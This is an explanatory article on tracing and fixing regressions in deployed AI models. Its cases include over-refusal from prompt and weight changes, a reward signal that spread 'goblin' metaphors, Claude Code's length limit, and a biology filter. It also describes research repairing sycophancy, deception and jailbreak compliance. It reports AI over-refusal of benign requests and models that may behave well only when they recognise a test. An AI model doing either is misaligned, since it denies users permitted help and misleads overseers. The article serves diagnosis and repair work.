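If a model gets worse after release, the cause may be the system prompt, a separate filter that blocks or redirects requests, or another product setting, so retraining the model may be the wrong response. To find the cause, the developer changes one part at a time and reruns the conversations that went wrong.

The logs should record which model wrote each bad reply. If a filter sent the request to a different model, the new weights did not contribute to the reply. The developer can then switch off the filter and run the old and new weights under both the old and new system prompts. The table gives invented over-refusal rates for the four combinations.

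| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 3% | 4% |
| **New weights** | 4% | 12% |

Each change alone adds 1 point, but together they add 9. A developer who tested the new weights only under the old prompt would have missed most of the problem. If over-refusal were 12% with the new weights and 3% with the old weights under either prompt, the fault would be in the weights.

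A comparison like this would have helped explain the GPT-4o update. One OpenAI employee mentioned a faulty system message. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback from users. Both explanations may be right, but OpenAI has not published results that separate the two effects.

### How goblins got into the weights

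OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a strange habit to its source in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, but no evaluation score collapsed. In November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

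The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, so staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which partly explained the habit. But goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, so the team suspected that training was strengthening it. They used Codex to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared the rewards for replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for replies that didn't:

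$$\text{uplift}=\bar r_{\text{with word}}-\bar r_{\text{without word}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing replies to the same task is important because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might naturally produce both more goblins and higher scores.

The comparison doesn't prove that the word itself raised the reward, because replies with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. A developer could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the edited reply. They could also investigate over-refusal by comparing the rewards for refusals and answers to the same harmless prompt.

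The Nerdy reward applied only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For example, if the rate under the Nerdy prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% elsewhere would have risen to about 0.03%. This is another case of training on one kind of prompt changing the replies to others.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse replies written by models as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy system prompt can't be the whole explanation. The most direct test would be to repeat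 the training without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

### The length limit in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic soon confirmed that its API, through which other developers use the same models, was unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in the product and not in the models' weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of responses. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but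 inconsistent decline.

Anthropic added the length limit because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote long responses. It instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions.

After the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Since the older model was affected too, the new weights could not be the whole cause. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it.

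A drop of this size is easy to miss. If 10% of coding tasks have a different result when the prompt changes, a developer would need about 870 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. With the 164 tasks in HumanEval, the chance would be less than 25%. The range of tests also mattered, because Anthropic reported the drop in only one test in its broader set.

Removing one line at a time can miss problems caused by several instructions together. If two lines each make replies too short, removing either one may change little. Anthropic said that the length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so it makes sense to also remove related lines in groups.

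The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a trial period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. More staff will use the exact public version of the product, because internal use had not at first reproduced the problems.

### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

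*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the biology filter and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. But without the filter, Fable 5 had refused almost none of Anthropic's benign test prompts. Training the model to refuse less would have left these blocks in place and might have made it more dangerous if someone got past the filter.

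Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff repaired the classifier over several weeks. They rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests across the company's products, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 cannot be used for professional drug research.

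The 85% figure doesn't show how much better the classifier became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because raising its threshold would also have reduced the number of blocks. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but doesn't say how many of them the classifier misses.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next model, reports that redirections fell by 85% for harmless, elementary biology questions, a narrower group than all redirected biology requests. It also reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filter per Claude Code session. Part of that second drop came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Developers who report such figures should separate requests that the old filter blocked by mistake from those that the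 new rules allow.

### Choosing a repair

The developer should first limit the harm, even if the cause is still unknown. It should also keep a copy of the faulty model, prompt and settings, because staff will need to reproduce the problem once users no longer see it.

| Repair | Speed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Within a day for GPT-4o | Leaves the weights as they are; can make other behaviour worse |
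| Restore the old version | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Loses the update's improvements and brings back the faults it fixed |
| Retrain a filter | Several weeks for Fable 5 | May let more harmful requests through |
| Remove a reward signal | Takes effect in the next training run | Loses the useful part of the signal |
| Filter the training data | Takes effect in the next training run | May remove good examples |
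| Retrain the model | Days or more, including tests | Can change any behaviour |

Rolling back to the old model is the safest choice when that model was acceptable. But if the update was meant to stop dangerous medical advice, a rollback brings that advice back, and a temporary prompt may be better.

A prompt patch doesn't reach businesses that write their own system prompts, and users can sometimes remove it. OpenAI used one to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, then published a command for launching Codex without it. Removing that instruction is harmless, but a safety rule needs stronger protection. A prompt written to reduce refusals may also make a model help with more harmful requests. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, different prompts moved the refusal threshold without making the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

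Removing a reward signal prevents the next model from learning the fault, but it does not repair a model already trained with that signal. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so Codex still needed the patch. If a signal is partly useful, as ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are, a developer can lower its weight instead of removing it.

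Data filtering needs the same care. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs in its data were appropriate, so a filter that deleted every mention of a creature would have removed good examples. Deleting every refusal in order to fix over-refusal would also remove the correct ones, so someone has to judge each refusal together with its prompt.

### Checking the repair for damage elsewhere

Retraining can fix a fault directly in the weights, but it can also cause new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested hundreds of such repairs. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. In the main experiments, the agents worked on one fault at a time in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt involved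 about half an hour of training on a single GPU.

The team rejected any repair that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Damage counted as clear only if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. Because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, the score usually had to drop by at least 11 to 13 points for this to happen.

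The best repair for each of the ten faults passed the check, but all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the repairs had no real effect on this score and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The experiments shared prompts and some models, so the results aren't fully independent, but the losses are probably real. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged. A fixed margin, as in the sample gate, would have caught the larger losses.

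One proposed repair for deception shows how such damage can arise. The target model, Gemma 2, repeated false statements placed in its prompt. Training it to ignore added text would fix this, but might also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions about format. The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the added statement was true, and included examples in which the model should follow an added instruction. Pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones applies the same idea.

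Jailbreak repairs needed a separate check for over-refusal. In one experiment, the team judged these repairs on a single safety test. On HarmBench, repairs that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while those that passed closed only 28.6%. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of benign requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

Chen and colleagues also had agents fix ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, scoring each attempt on long simulated conversations. Repairs had to pass four new checks:

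- **Over-refusal.** The model could not refuse benign requests measurably more often than before.
- **Coherence.** A model that writes nonsense looks harmless because its replies contain nothing to object to.
- **Awareness of testing.** A model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests.
- **Other faults.** None of the ten could get significantly worse.

Of 340 repaired versions, 73 failed at least one check, and 69 of those failed on over-refusal. Only two failed because one of the ten faults had become significantly worse. The highest-scoring version earned 48.0 points for reducing the faults but refused too often, while the best version that passed earned 21.6. Fixing one safety fault therefore rarely made another much worse, and the main side effect was reduced helpfulness.

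The winning version only just passed the over-refusal check, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit. The winner of a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When a developer picks the best of hundreds of candidates, the winner will sometimes have passed by luck, so the developer should test it again on new prompts.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had roughly 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues caution that the work covers only ten faults, and that they did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning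 on other tasks. A developer that updates a product several times a year should keep the prompts that exposed the fault and rerun them after every later training stage.
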